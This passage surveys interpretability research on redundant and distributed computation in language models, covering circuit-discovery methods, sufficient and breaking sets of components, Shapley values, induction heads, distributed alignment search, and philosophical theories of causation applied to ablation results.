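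The chain's success in isolation is also odd because head 7 in layer 10 is one of the two negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit. The wiring may explain this. An attention head has separate inputs for where it attends and what it copies, and the chain keeps only the input for copying. Without the other input, the head attends evenly across the sentence, where the repeated name occurs twice and the right name once. A head that lowers the logits of the names it attends to would then lower the repeated name's logit more, leaving the right name ahead. If this explanation is right, the isolated chain reaches the right answer by a method that the full model does not use.

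The chain as a whole did seem hard to replace. Without its three edges, the earlier subgraphs averaged 52.3% accuracy, and a search that could not use those edges found no subgraph above 80% accuracy. Chen and colleagues then split the prompts by the order of the names and found sparse, accurate subgraphs for each half without the chain. But splitting the prompts makes the task easier. If every sentence has the form "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is always the second name, so a subgraph could copy that name without detecting which name is repeated.

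### How the standard of sufficiency affects the count

The number of sufficient circuits also depends on how much a circuit has to do to count as sufficient. Chen and colleagues ran EdgePruning with two objectives. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to choose the right name, and by 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token.

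The replacement value also affects how much the circuits from different runs overlap. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, varying the arbitrary order in which it visits the heads within a layer. When they used activations from corrupted prompts as replacements, 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one circuit appeared in every circuit (29%). When they used zeros, 302 of 6,951 did (4%).

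Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, found a similar dependence in a simulation of the neurons that make a fruit fly walk. They scored the loss of walking from 0 to 1. With a permitted loss of 0.05, a published circuit of 148 neurons was the only one of its size that they could certify as sufficient. Removing one of its neurons caused a loss of 0.912, but replacing it with a particular other neuron reduced the loss to 0.078. Alternative circuits therefore existed at a permitted loss of 0.10.

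Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. If there are more subsets of edges than distinguishable sums, some subsets must have nearly the same effect.

The proof uses matching sums to show that two circuits resemble each other, but it assumes that their logits stay close to those of the full model. The counting argument also weakens as prompts are added. The theorem's simplified graph has one edge for each attention head and MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and $2^{156}$ possible subsets. Even if the sum can take only two distinguishable values on each prompt, 156 prompts allow $2^{156}$ combinations, as many as there are subsets, and the argument no longer guarantees a match.

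### Different circuits for one mechanism

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026; Niu also worked on *All Circuits Lead to Rome*) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The researchers drew the words from one of four bands of frequency in the training data, or from all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

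In the largest model, most of the variation between circuits that at first looked specialised for common or rare words came from repeating the extraction. Circuits for different conditions shared 37% of their edges on average, and two circuits for the same condition shared only 39%. Circuits from repeated extractions also worked almost equally well on each other's test prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differing edges had different functions. In the largest model, adding the edges that distinguished one condition's circuit from the others to the edges common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that condition and by 73.3 points on the others. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and the full circuit.

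They also swapped the residual stream at the last position between prompts from different frequency bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same kind of analysis detected the difference.

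In this study too, removing a circuit stopped the behaviour. Accuracy fell to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others. Each circuit was therefore necessary, even though many others were also sufficient. The circuits relied on a largely shared mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous word and others use that information to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Interchangeable routes seem to surround this mechanism, and ACDC keeps different ones in different runs.

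The variation was mostly in the edges between components, so comparing only the components would show far less of it. In the largest model, keeping only the edges common to all conditions gave an accuracy 85 points lower than keeping every outgoing edge from the same components.

This account of one core with varying connections also fits the 11 edges that were kept in all 20 searches in GPT-2 small, although the two studies are not directly comparable. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts, the circuits in their three largest models almost stopped working. Their evidence comes from one copying task and a smaller study of subject-verb agreement. They did not test for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

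### The Lion King neurons

Researchers can also ask whether different sets of components would each *change* an answer. Yavuz describes a 2026 demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire using Qwen3-32B. The model answered "Scar" to a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. After Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba". The probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without these neurons, compared with 0.91 after the removal of 18 random neurons from the same layers. This comparison shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons do or whether removing other neurons would have had the same effect.

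Yavuz studied these questions in three smaller models, with new groups of neurons. Answering "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" takes two steps, from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each such question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model is given only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?". This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases, while random groups of 12 neurons never did.

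Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

| Model | Questions flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest flipping set, across questions | Smallest flipping set, *Lion King* | Questions with separate flipping sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 | 7 of 8 |

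The last column counts the questions for which two sets with no neuron in common would each flip the answer. Yavuz identified these pairs from the logits and did not check what text the models would generate. For the *Lion King* question in Qwen3-1.7B, Yavuz did check the generated text for four sets of four neurons. Each set produced "Simba", but all four sets shared two neurons.

A single mechanism can have several separate flipping sets. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and a scaled sum of their individual effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin between the right answer and the intermediate one by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the group divides into three separate sets of four. If the margin is 6.5, it takes seven neurons, so any two flipping sets share at least two. The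 neurons work the same way in both cases, and only the model's confidence differs.

Yavuz's results fit this explanation. Separate flipping sets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, so the exact contrast is exploratory.

Each set is enough to produce "Simba", but the unmodified model did not answer "Simba", so there was no overdetermined behaviour to explain. For the original answer, "Scar", they are breaking sets. The patches also raised the logit of the intermediate answer by a median of 4.1, so they did not work only by removing support for "Scar". But to the extent that they did, "Scar" depended on both sets, since disrupting either one flipped the answer. If "Scar" had been overdetermined, either set would have kept it in place after the other was disrupted.

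## Testing sets of components when the effect is spread over many

When an effect survives the removal of any one component, researchers can only find the components responsible by removing or keeping several at once. A model has far too many groups of components to test them all, but the result for one group often determines the results for others.

### Sufficient sets and breaking sets

A minimal sufficient set of components preserves the behaviour when researchers ablate everything else, but not if they also ablate any of its members. Ablating all of a minimal breaking set in the full model destroys the behaviour, but ablating only part of the set does not.

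Suppose a model can produce a behaviour by either of two routes, one through components A and B and the other through C and D. The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C, D}. To stop the behaviour, a researcher has to disable at least one component in each route, so the minimal breaking sets are {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C} and {B, D}. Every breaking set shares a member with every sufficient set.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that this always holds if sufficiency is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. The argument is short:

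1. Suppose a breaking set X and a sufficient set S have no member in common.
2. Removing X from the full model then leaves all of S in place.
3. Since S is sufficient and extra components do no harm, the remaining model still produces the behaviour.
4. But X is a breaking set, so the remaining model cannot produce it. The two sets must therefore share a member.

Conversely, removing a set that shares a member with every sufficient set leaves no sufficient set intact, so the behaviour breaks. A researcher who knows all the minimal sufficient sets can therefore work out all the minimal breaking sets, and vice versa. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (2025) proves a similar relation for the input features of decision trees.

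A single component is therefore necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient set. If no single removal breaks a monotonic behaviour, there must be at least two minimal sufficient sets, and no component belongs to all of them. These sets need not be separate mechanisms. In the two-of-three circuit, for example, any two of them share a component.

### Heads that oppose the answer

Monotonicity fails when some components reduce the behaviour. Suppose heads P and Q each add 2 to the logit difference, head N subtracts 3, and the difference is 0 without them. With all three active, the difference is +1, so the model answers correctly. Removing only P leaves 2 − 3 = −1, so P is a breaking set. Keeping only Q gives +2, so Q is a sufficient set that does not contain P. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit difference, as N does.

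Hadad and colleagues give an example with three units whose combined output is $u - v + w$, where $u$ and $v$ are always equal. Removing any one unit changes the output, so all three pass a test that removes one unit at a time. But removing $u$ and $v$ together does not change the output, because $w$ is sufficient by itself. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, found similar problems with the three criteria from the indirect-object study. Removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete, and a circuit that meets all three criteria can contain a smaller one that also meets them.

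A stricter standard of sufficiency restores monotonicity. Hadad and colleagues require a circuit to match the model whatever values the outside components take within a chosen range, including mixtures of values from different inputs. Adding a component to a sufficient circuit keeps it sufficient, because the component is then fixed at its true value, which is one of the values for which the smaller circuit already matched the model. By this standard $w$ is no longer sufficient, because $u$ and $v$ could take different values. The only sufficient set contains all three units.

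Checking a continuous range of values requires software that proves properties of networks, and this software is slow. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, the certified search took about 12 minutes per circuit, compared with 0.1 seconds for a search using zero ablation. Only 58% of the circuits from the faster search met the certified search's stricter standard.

### Searching without testing every subset

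A set of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but GPT-2 small's 144 heads have about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets.

A greedy search such as ACDC tests each component once, so it needs $n$ tests. If sufficiency is monotonic, the result is a minimal sufficient set. The search kept each remaining component because a larger circuit failed without it, so the smaller final circuit must fail without it too. Without monotonicity, the search can repeat its passes until no single component can be removed, which takes up to about $n^2/2$ tests and may still miss a smaller sufficient set. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proposed a faster search that halves the range of candidates at each step. It needs about eight tests for 144 heads, but guarantees only that the resulting circuit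 contains at least one component whose removal makes it fail.

Hadad and colleagues also use the relation between the two kinds of set to find the smallest circuit. They test all small sets to find those that break the behaviour, then compute the smallest set that shares a member with each of them. No sufficient set can be smaller. In the example with two routes, testing every pair would reveal the four breaking sets, and the smallest sets that share a member with all four are {A, B} and {C, D}. On small vision networks, where they tested sets of up to three components, some greedy circuits matched this lower bound. The same procedure on 144 heads would need about 498,000 tests. It would find no breaking sets in the 20-head example, where a researcher must remove at least ten heads to stop the model from preferring the right answer.

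In cumulative ablation, the researcher removes the top component in a ranking, then the top two, then the top three, and records how the behaviour declines. With $n$ components, this takes at most $n$ runs per prompt. If the behaviour fails after $k$ removals, those $k$ components contain a minimal breaking set, but a different ranking might have led to a smaller one.

Learned masks avoid the need for a ranking. Each component $i$ gets a weight $m_i$ between 0 and 1, which mixes its normal activation $a_i$ with a replacement value $\tilde a_i$:

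$$a_i' = m_i a_i + (1-m_i)\tilde a_i$$

Gradient descent can search for a sufficient set by lowering as many mask weights as possible while preserving the behaviour, or for a breaking set by lowering as few as possible while destroying it. Because all the weights change together, the mask can pick out components that matter only jointly. But each run returns only one set, which is not guaranteed to be minimal. The set may also work in isolation by a method that the full model does not use, as the overlapping subgraphs of GPT-2 small showed.

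### Shapley values and interactions

Researchers may also want to divide an effect among the components that produce it. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to share a team's winnings among its members, and the same formula applies to a network. Let $v(S)$ be the strength of the behaviour when only the components in $S$ are intact. Starting with everything ablated, imagine restoring the components one at a time in a random order. The Shapley value of component $i$ is the average increase in $v$ at the moment when $i$ returns:

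$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ return before $i$. The components' values add up to the whole effect, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.

The pairwise interaction measures how far two components' joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects:

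$$I_{AB} = v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

In A AND B, the behaviour has strength 1 if both components are intact and 0 otherwise. Restoring A first adds 0 and restoring it second adds 1, so its Shapley value is the average, ½. In A OR B, where either component is enough, restoring A first adds 1 and restoring it second adds 0, so its Shapley value is also ½. The interactions differ: 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR.

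| How A and B combine | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | ½ | ½ | +1 |
| A OR B | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| A + B, in equal parts | ½ | ½ | 0 |

Shapley values alone therefore cannot distinguish two components that need each other from two that can replace each other.

With only two components, a component's Shapley value is the average of its noising and denoising effects. The interaction between the two components is the noising effect minus the denoising effect, which is the measure Vaidyanathan and colleagues used.

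With more than two components, a pair's interaction depends on which others are intact. In the two-of-three circuit, A and B have an interaction of +1 when D is ablated and −1 when it is intact. These average to 0, which is also the interaction between inputs whose effects add. Each input has a Shapley value of one-third, even though noising or denoising it alone has no effect.

Computing an exact Shapley value requires testing every subset of components, so in practice researchers average over a sample of random orders. Many of the backgrounds in that average have most of the model ablated and never occur in normal use. Removing a component with a Shapley value of ½ from the full model can therefore destroy the behaviour, as in the AND case, or leave it unchanged, as in the OR case, rather than halving it.

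### Flipping an answer with a group of heads

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, showed vision-language models pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. They kept the pictures for which a model answered "blue" when asked about the strawberry shown and "red" when asked what colour a strawberry usually is. They patched between the two questions to identify heads that carried the difference between the answers. They then set these heads to zero at the last token, one at a time and all together, to see whether the model would switch from the remembered colour to the visible one.

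| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures tested | 212 | 121 |
| Heads in the group | 21 | 8 |
| Answers flipped by the whole group | 68.4% | 95.9% |
| Answers flipped by the most effective single head | 9.4% | 58.7% |
| Share of the group's flips that no single head achieved | 85.5% | 35.3% |

In Qwen-VL 7B, removing the group flipped 145 answers, and removing any one head alone was not enough to flip 124 of them. In PaliGemma 3B, removing the group flipped 116 answers, including 41 that did not flip when heads were removed one at a time. So even within one model and one task, the minimal breaking set could be a single head for one picture and several heads for another. Removing the groups flipped only 2.4% and 0.8% of answers to questions about the visible colour.

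Lietzow and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to redundancy, but it could also arise from separate effects that add up, as with Yavuz's neurons. Removing individual heads lowered the remembered colour's margin by 0.2 to 1.7, so these heads contributed measurably even where no single removal flipped the answer.

### The heads around the induction heads

Induction heads continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed an earlier match. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, used GPT-2 small's weights to estimate how strongly each head's output can feed into each later head, then grouped heads with strong links. One group of 30 heads contained all five of the model's clearest induction heads. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of the indirect-object study.)

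Wang tested the group by giving the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The model predicts the repeat far better than the first pass, and the difference in loss measures how much it gains by copying. Wang replaced the outputs of chosen heads with their averages and measured how much of this gain disappeared.

| Heads ablated | Number of heads | Copying gain lost | Median loss for matched random sets |
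|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| One previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| The remaining heads in the group | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
| Previous-token head and the 24 others | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

The group clearly matters, and its parts combine in two ways under the interaction formula, where $v$ is the share of the gain that remains. For the previous-token head and the 24 others, the interaction is 1 − 0.981 − 0.865 + 0.271, or about −0.58, so they can largely replace each other. For the five induction heads and the other 25, it is 1 − 0.392 − 0.271 + 0.053, or +0.39, so they partly need each other. This fits the usual account, in which induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token. If several earlier heads can do that job, losing one of them would do little damage.

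The result also held in GPT-2 medium, where the five clearest induction heads accounted for only 4.7% of the gain and a group of 47 heads for 93.4%. In Pythia-160m, removing more heads did not always do more damage. Removing 22 heads from the group destroyed 92.1% of the gain, but removing the group's three induction heads as well reduced the damage to 86.2%. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of the same size destroyed 63.5% of the gain, so the group's effect there is hard to interpret.

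Wang also applied cumulative ablation to the neurons that feed the induction heads in GPT-2 small, ranked by the strength of their links. Removing the top 100 neurons reduced the gain by 0.6%, the top 300 by 3.4%, and the top 1,000 by 19.5%, while removing 1,000 random neurons from the same layers reduced it by 0.1%. The top-ranked neurons therefore do contribute to the gain, but their contribution is spread over hundreds of them.

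### Too few heads, or the wrong ones

Choosing heads by their individual effects can produce a set that is neither sufficient nor necessary. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) took six layers of Gemma 4 31B, containing 192 heads, froze their weights, and trained small input and output layers around them for four tasks: copying bit strings, adding binary numbers, applying a rule to a row of cells, and recalling a stored item from a cue. Four heads stood out for having large effects when ablated alone and attending strongly to matching words in English text.

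Keeping only these four heads gave an error rate of 0.48–0.50 on every task, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. Keeping four random heads did no better. Removing only the original four raised the error rate from 0.22–0.27 to 0.43–0.47 on three tasks, but only from 0.05 to 0.07 on the recall task.

This is surprising because one of the four heads had the largest individual effect on recall, raising the error by 0.097. Bektursun attributes it to the trained input and output layers, which can make use of different heads each time even though the heads do not change. Bektursun also concludes that the computation is distributed across the six layers. The test that keeps four heads shows only that four are too few. Since the next size tested was 188, the smallest sufficient set could contain a dozen heads or more than a hundred.

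A bad ranking of components can also make an effect look distributed. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) studies Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in individual cells. Researchers have used attention patterns in such models to infer which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links. The behaviour to explain was the model's ability to predict, from its attention, which genes would respond when experimenters suppressed another gene. Kendiukhov measured this by AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

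| Heads ablated | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 | 0.704 |
| Top 10 | 0.704 |
| Top 20 | 0.703 |
| Top 50 | 0.701 |
| 20 random heads | 0.697 |
| Bottom 5 | 0.706 |

Removing the top-ranked heads never had a statistically significant effect, but removing 20 random heads did significant harm and removing the five lowest-ranked heads brought a significant improvement. Interventions on the top heads changed the model's logits 23 times as much as interventions on the same number of random heads, so they were not too weak to matter.

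Kendiukhov attributes the null results to redundancy spread across the network, but redundancy alone does not explain why removing random heads mattered more than removing the top-ranked ones. The ranking seems to have failed, because a head's attention can resemble known biology without the head contributing to the prediction. Even removing random heads lowered the AUC by only 0.007, so the experiment provides little evidence about how many heads are needed for the prediction.

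A flat curve in cumulative ablation can mean that the effect is spread over many components or that the ranking put the wrong ones first. Ablating random sets of the same size helps to tell these apart.

### Many neurons, one direction

Whether an effect is distributed also depends on what counts as a component. Suppose a layer represents a quantity $s$ with 100 neurons, each with activation $0.1s$. A later component multiplies each activation by 0.1 and adds up the results to get $s$. Ablating one neuron changes the sum to $0.99s$, so the effect appears to be spread over 100 components.

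The 100 activations also form a vector, $s$ times the unit vector $(0.1, 0.1, \ldots, 0.1)$. The quantity is therefore a coordinate along one direction, and deleting that direction removes the quantity completely. The same neurons could represent a second quantity $t$ by adding $0.1t$ to half of the activations and subtracting it from the other half. Deleting the first direction would leave $t$ intact, but ablating all 100 neurons would destroy both quantities.

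The same applies to heads. An effect can be spread over many heads but carried by a single direction in the residual stream. If 20 heads each write 0.5 along that direction, removing one head removes a twentieth of the signal, while deleting the direction removes all of it.

Wang also tested directions, choosing from those that many heads read from or write to. The two chosen carried the most information about position relative to information about tokens. Deleting these two of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions before every layer and before the output destroyed 92.3% of the copying gain, while deleting two random dimensions destroyed 0.2%. Across six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, the loss from deleting the chosen directions ranged from 82% to 96%.

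The two directions are a much smaller breaking set than the 30 heads, but deleting them also damaged other behaviour. Loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.51 when Wang ablated the 30 heads, and by 8.1 to 9.7 nats in the three Pythia models. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the Pythia models had lost most of their ability to predict text. The directions were necessary for copying, but the experiment does not show that they carry a signal specific to it.

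### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

To show that a direction represents a particular quantity, a researcher needs to predict what the model will do when that quantity changes. Causal abstraction provides a way to test such predictions. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and checks whether intervening on a variable has the same result as intervening on the matching part. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops this method into a general theory for interpretability.

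Suppose a network adds three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$, and a researcher thinks it first computes $P = a + b$ and then adds $c$.

1. The researcher chooses a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). Their correct answers are 6 and 15.
2. In the algorithm, $P$ is 9 on the source input. Combining it with the base input's $c$ gives 9 + 3 = 12.
3. The researcher copies the part of the network thought to hold $P$ from the source run into the base run.
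4. If that part does hold $P$, the network should answer 12.

This test is stricter than checking whether a patch restores the source answer. If the patched part held the final sum, the network would answer 15 and the hypothesis would fail. The researcher repeats the test over many pairs of inputs and records how often the network and the algorithm agree.

Copying whole neurons or heads cannot isolate a quantity that shares them with other quantities. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method behind the disputed directions in GPT-2 small, instead learns a rotation of the activation vector and copies only some of the rotated coordinates. If $R$ is the rotation, the patched activation is

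$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{\top}\begin{bmatrix}(R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1:k}\\[2pt](R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1:d}\end{bmatrix}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vector and $k$ is the number of coordinates copied. Gradient descent adjusts $R$, with the model's own weights fixed, until the patched model's answers match the algorithm's. The researcher then tests the rotation on new pairs of inputs. With $k = 1$, this is patching along a single direction.

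Varying $k$, the number of coordinates swapped, shows how widely the layer spreads the quantity. If swapping one coordinate gives as much agreement as swapping many, the quantity lies in one direction, however many neurons contribute to it. If agreement keeps rising as $k$ grows, the quantity may occupy several directions. Swapping the coordinates tests only sufficiency; testing necessity requires replacing them with uninformative values. A successful swap also does not show which earlier heads wrote the quantity, or rule out that it used a direction the model normally leaves unused.

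Whether a network agrees with an algorithm also depends on the inputs tested. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, describes a model whose output depends on only one of its two inputs. If the inputs are equal in every test case, an algorithm that names the wrong input as the cause can still pass, but its predictions fail when the inputs differ. One commenter replied that the explanation should include the condition that the inputs are equal. The author answered that this would make the predictions correct but would not make the algorithm a good account of how the model works. In the addition example, if $a$ and $b$ were equal in every test, the researcher could not tell whether the network computes $a + b$ or doubles $a$.

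## Whether “no single component is necessary” is a causal result

If a model keeps its behaviour whichever component researchers remove, a sceptic can argue that they have found no cause:

1. A component causes a behaviour only if the behaviour would have failed without it.
2. Researchers removed each component in turn, and the behaviour never failed.
3. Therefore no component causes the behaviour, and the researchers have not found a cause.

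Premise 1 is the but-for test, and even by that test the conclusion goes too far, because a group can pass even when none of its members does. In *Causes and Explanations*, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl consider two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest, where either match alone would have burned it down. Neither match is a but-for cause of the fire, but the fact that at least one arsonist dropped a match is, since otherwise there would have been no fire.

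The sceptic can therefore conclude at most that no *single* component is a cause, and even that depends on premise 1. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several alternatives to that premise, largely because of cases like the arsonists.

### Theories built for redundant causes

Two of the invented circuits make good test cases. In A OR B, component C needs a signal from either A or B. In the two-of-three circuit, C needs signals from any two of A, B and D. In both circuits, all the signals are present in the normal run, and removing any one of them changes nothing.

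J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Philosophers call this an INUS condition. In the two-of-three circuit, A meets every part of the definition. A is insufficient alone, but it is a necessary part of the pair {A, B}, which is sufficient. The pair is unnecessary because {B, D} is also sufficient. In A OR B, A is also insufficient alone, even though its signal looks sufficient, because the behaviour needs C to be working too. The sufficient condition is A together with C.

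The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a similar test for deciding who caused a particular harm. According to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), an event is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Such an event is a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. Each input in both circuits passes this test.

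A component is necessary if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set, but it passes the NESS test if it belongs to at least one.

However, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* points out that Wright's test does not define "sufficient". On a loose reading, Billy's throw caused the bottle to break even though Suzy's rock hit it first, because a well-aimed throw is enough to break a bottle. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) notes that Wright and Pearl agree that causal sufficiency differs from logical sufficiency, and argues that structural equations can make Wright's test precise. Interpretability researchers have the same problem. If "sufficient" means that a set of components sustains the behaviour when everything else is ablated, a dormant backup head could pass the NESS test despite contributing nothing in the normal run.

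### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and Pearl's original definition applies the but-for test after a change to the background. In A OR B, switching B off makes the behaviour depend on A, so A is a cause, and by the same argument so is B. In the two-of-three circuit, switching D off makes the behaviour depend on both A and B. The definition also requires that the behaviour continues under the changed background while A stays active, which is true in both circuits.

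Allowing any change to the background when testing for causes gives odd results. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses an election that one candidate wins by 17 votes to 2. If there is also a third candidate, who gets no votes, the original definition counts the loser's two supporters as causes of the winner's victory. This is because if eight of the winner's supporters had switched to the third candidate, the score would have been 9–2–8, and the winner would only have tied if one of the loser's supporters had also switched to the third candidate. In a neural network, where researchers can set activations to almost any value, a search over such backgrounds could count components that oppose the behaviour as causes of it.

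Halpern's modified definition permits only backgrounds that hold other variables at the values they actually had. A set $X$ is a cause of an outcome $\varphi$ if both occurred, and there are other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\ \neg\varphi$$

This means that changing $X$ to some other value $x'$, while holding $W$ at $w$, prevents the outcome. The definition also requires that no smaller part of $X$ meet this condition. In A OR B, neither input qualifies alone, because the other was on and the definition no longer allows a researcher to switch it off. The pair {A, B} is the cause, and Halpern calls each member part of a cause. The two-of-three circuit has three overlapping causes: {A, B}, {A, D} and {B, D}. In the 17–2 election, any eight of the winner's supporters form a cause, because the winner would lose 9–10 if they switched to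 the other candidate.

Holding variables at their actual values also explains why Suzy's throw is a cause and Billy's is not. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. Researchers do the same thing when they ablate the name movers and freeze the backup heads at their original outputs.

But with this operation, something that made no net difference can also count as a cause. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If one holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival under every version of the definition. Halpern accepts that this seems unreasonable, since the antidote only neutralised a threat that it had provoked. Similarly,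 if a later component fully cancels a head's output, the head looks important when researchers freeze that component.

Whether a component counts as a cause can also depend on which variables the researcher includes. Take the two-neuron version of the two-of-three circuit, ReLU($x-1$) − ReLU($x-2$), where $x$ is the number of signals. Removing A lowers the neurons from 2 and 1 to 1 and 0, which leaves C at 1. But if the researcher includes the neurons as variables and holds the second at its actual value of 1, removing A gives 1 − 1 = 0, so A is a cause by itself. "No single input is a cause" is therefore true only in the graph that omits the neurons. Redundancy among heads can also look like compensation among neurons, since the behaviour survives here only because the second neuron subtracts less.

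Halpern obtains a similar result by adding variables that record whether lightning, a match or both started a forest fire. He considers this a merit of the definition, because someone who includes such variables presumably cares how the fire started.

### Interventionism and degrees of responsibility

In his book *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward defines one variable as a cause of another if intervening on the first would change the second while the remaining variables are held at some suitable values. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) groups Woodward's account of causation between particular events with Halpern and Pearl's, because both make a permitted change to the model and then test for dependence, though they differ in which changes they permit.

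On Woodward's account, A is a cause in both circuits. Denoising A in the corrupted run shows this for A OR B, because B is off there. To show it for the two-of-three circuit, the researcher needs a run with B on and D off, and neither the clean nor the corrupted run has that combination.

| Account | Causes in A OR B | Causes in the two-of-three circuit |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | The pair only | Each pair, but no single input |
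| INUS and NESS | A and B separately | Each input separately |
| Original Halpern-Pearl | A and B separately | Each input separately |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl, inputs only | The pair only | Each pair, but no single input |
| Woodward | A and B separately | Each input separately |

The accounts disagree about the word "cause" more than about which components are involved. If adding components never stops the behaviour, every member of a minimal sufficient set also belongs to a minimal breaking set. Suppose A belongs to a minimal sufficient set S:

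1. Ablate A and everything outside S. Only S without A remains, which is not sufficient, so the behaviour fails.
2. Restore the ablated components one at a time, keeping each restoration only if the behaviour still fails.
3. The components that stay ablated form a minimal breaking set. A must be one of them, because otherwise all of S would be intact and the behaviour would have returned.

So if the model contains only these inputs, a component that passes the NESS test is at least part of a cause under the modified definition.

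Researchers can also report a degree instead of choosing between "cause" and "part of a cause". Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a measure that he developed with Hana Chockler:

$$\text{responsibility} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

Here $N$ is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate. In an election won 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. Each input has a responsibility of 1 in A AND B, and ½ in A OR B. Shapley values are ½ in both cases, so they cannot distinguish them. In the example with 20 heads, nine others must be removed before removing one more stops the model from preferring the right answer, so each head's responsibility is 1/10.

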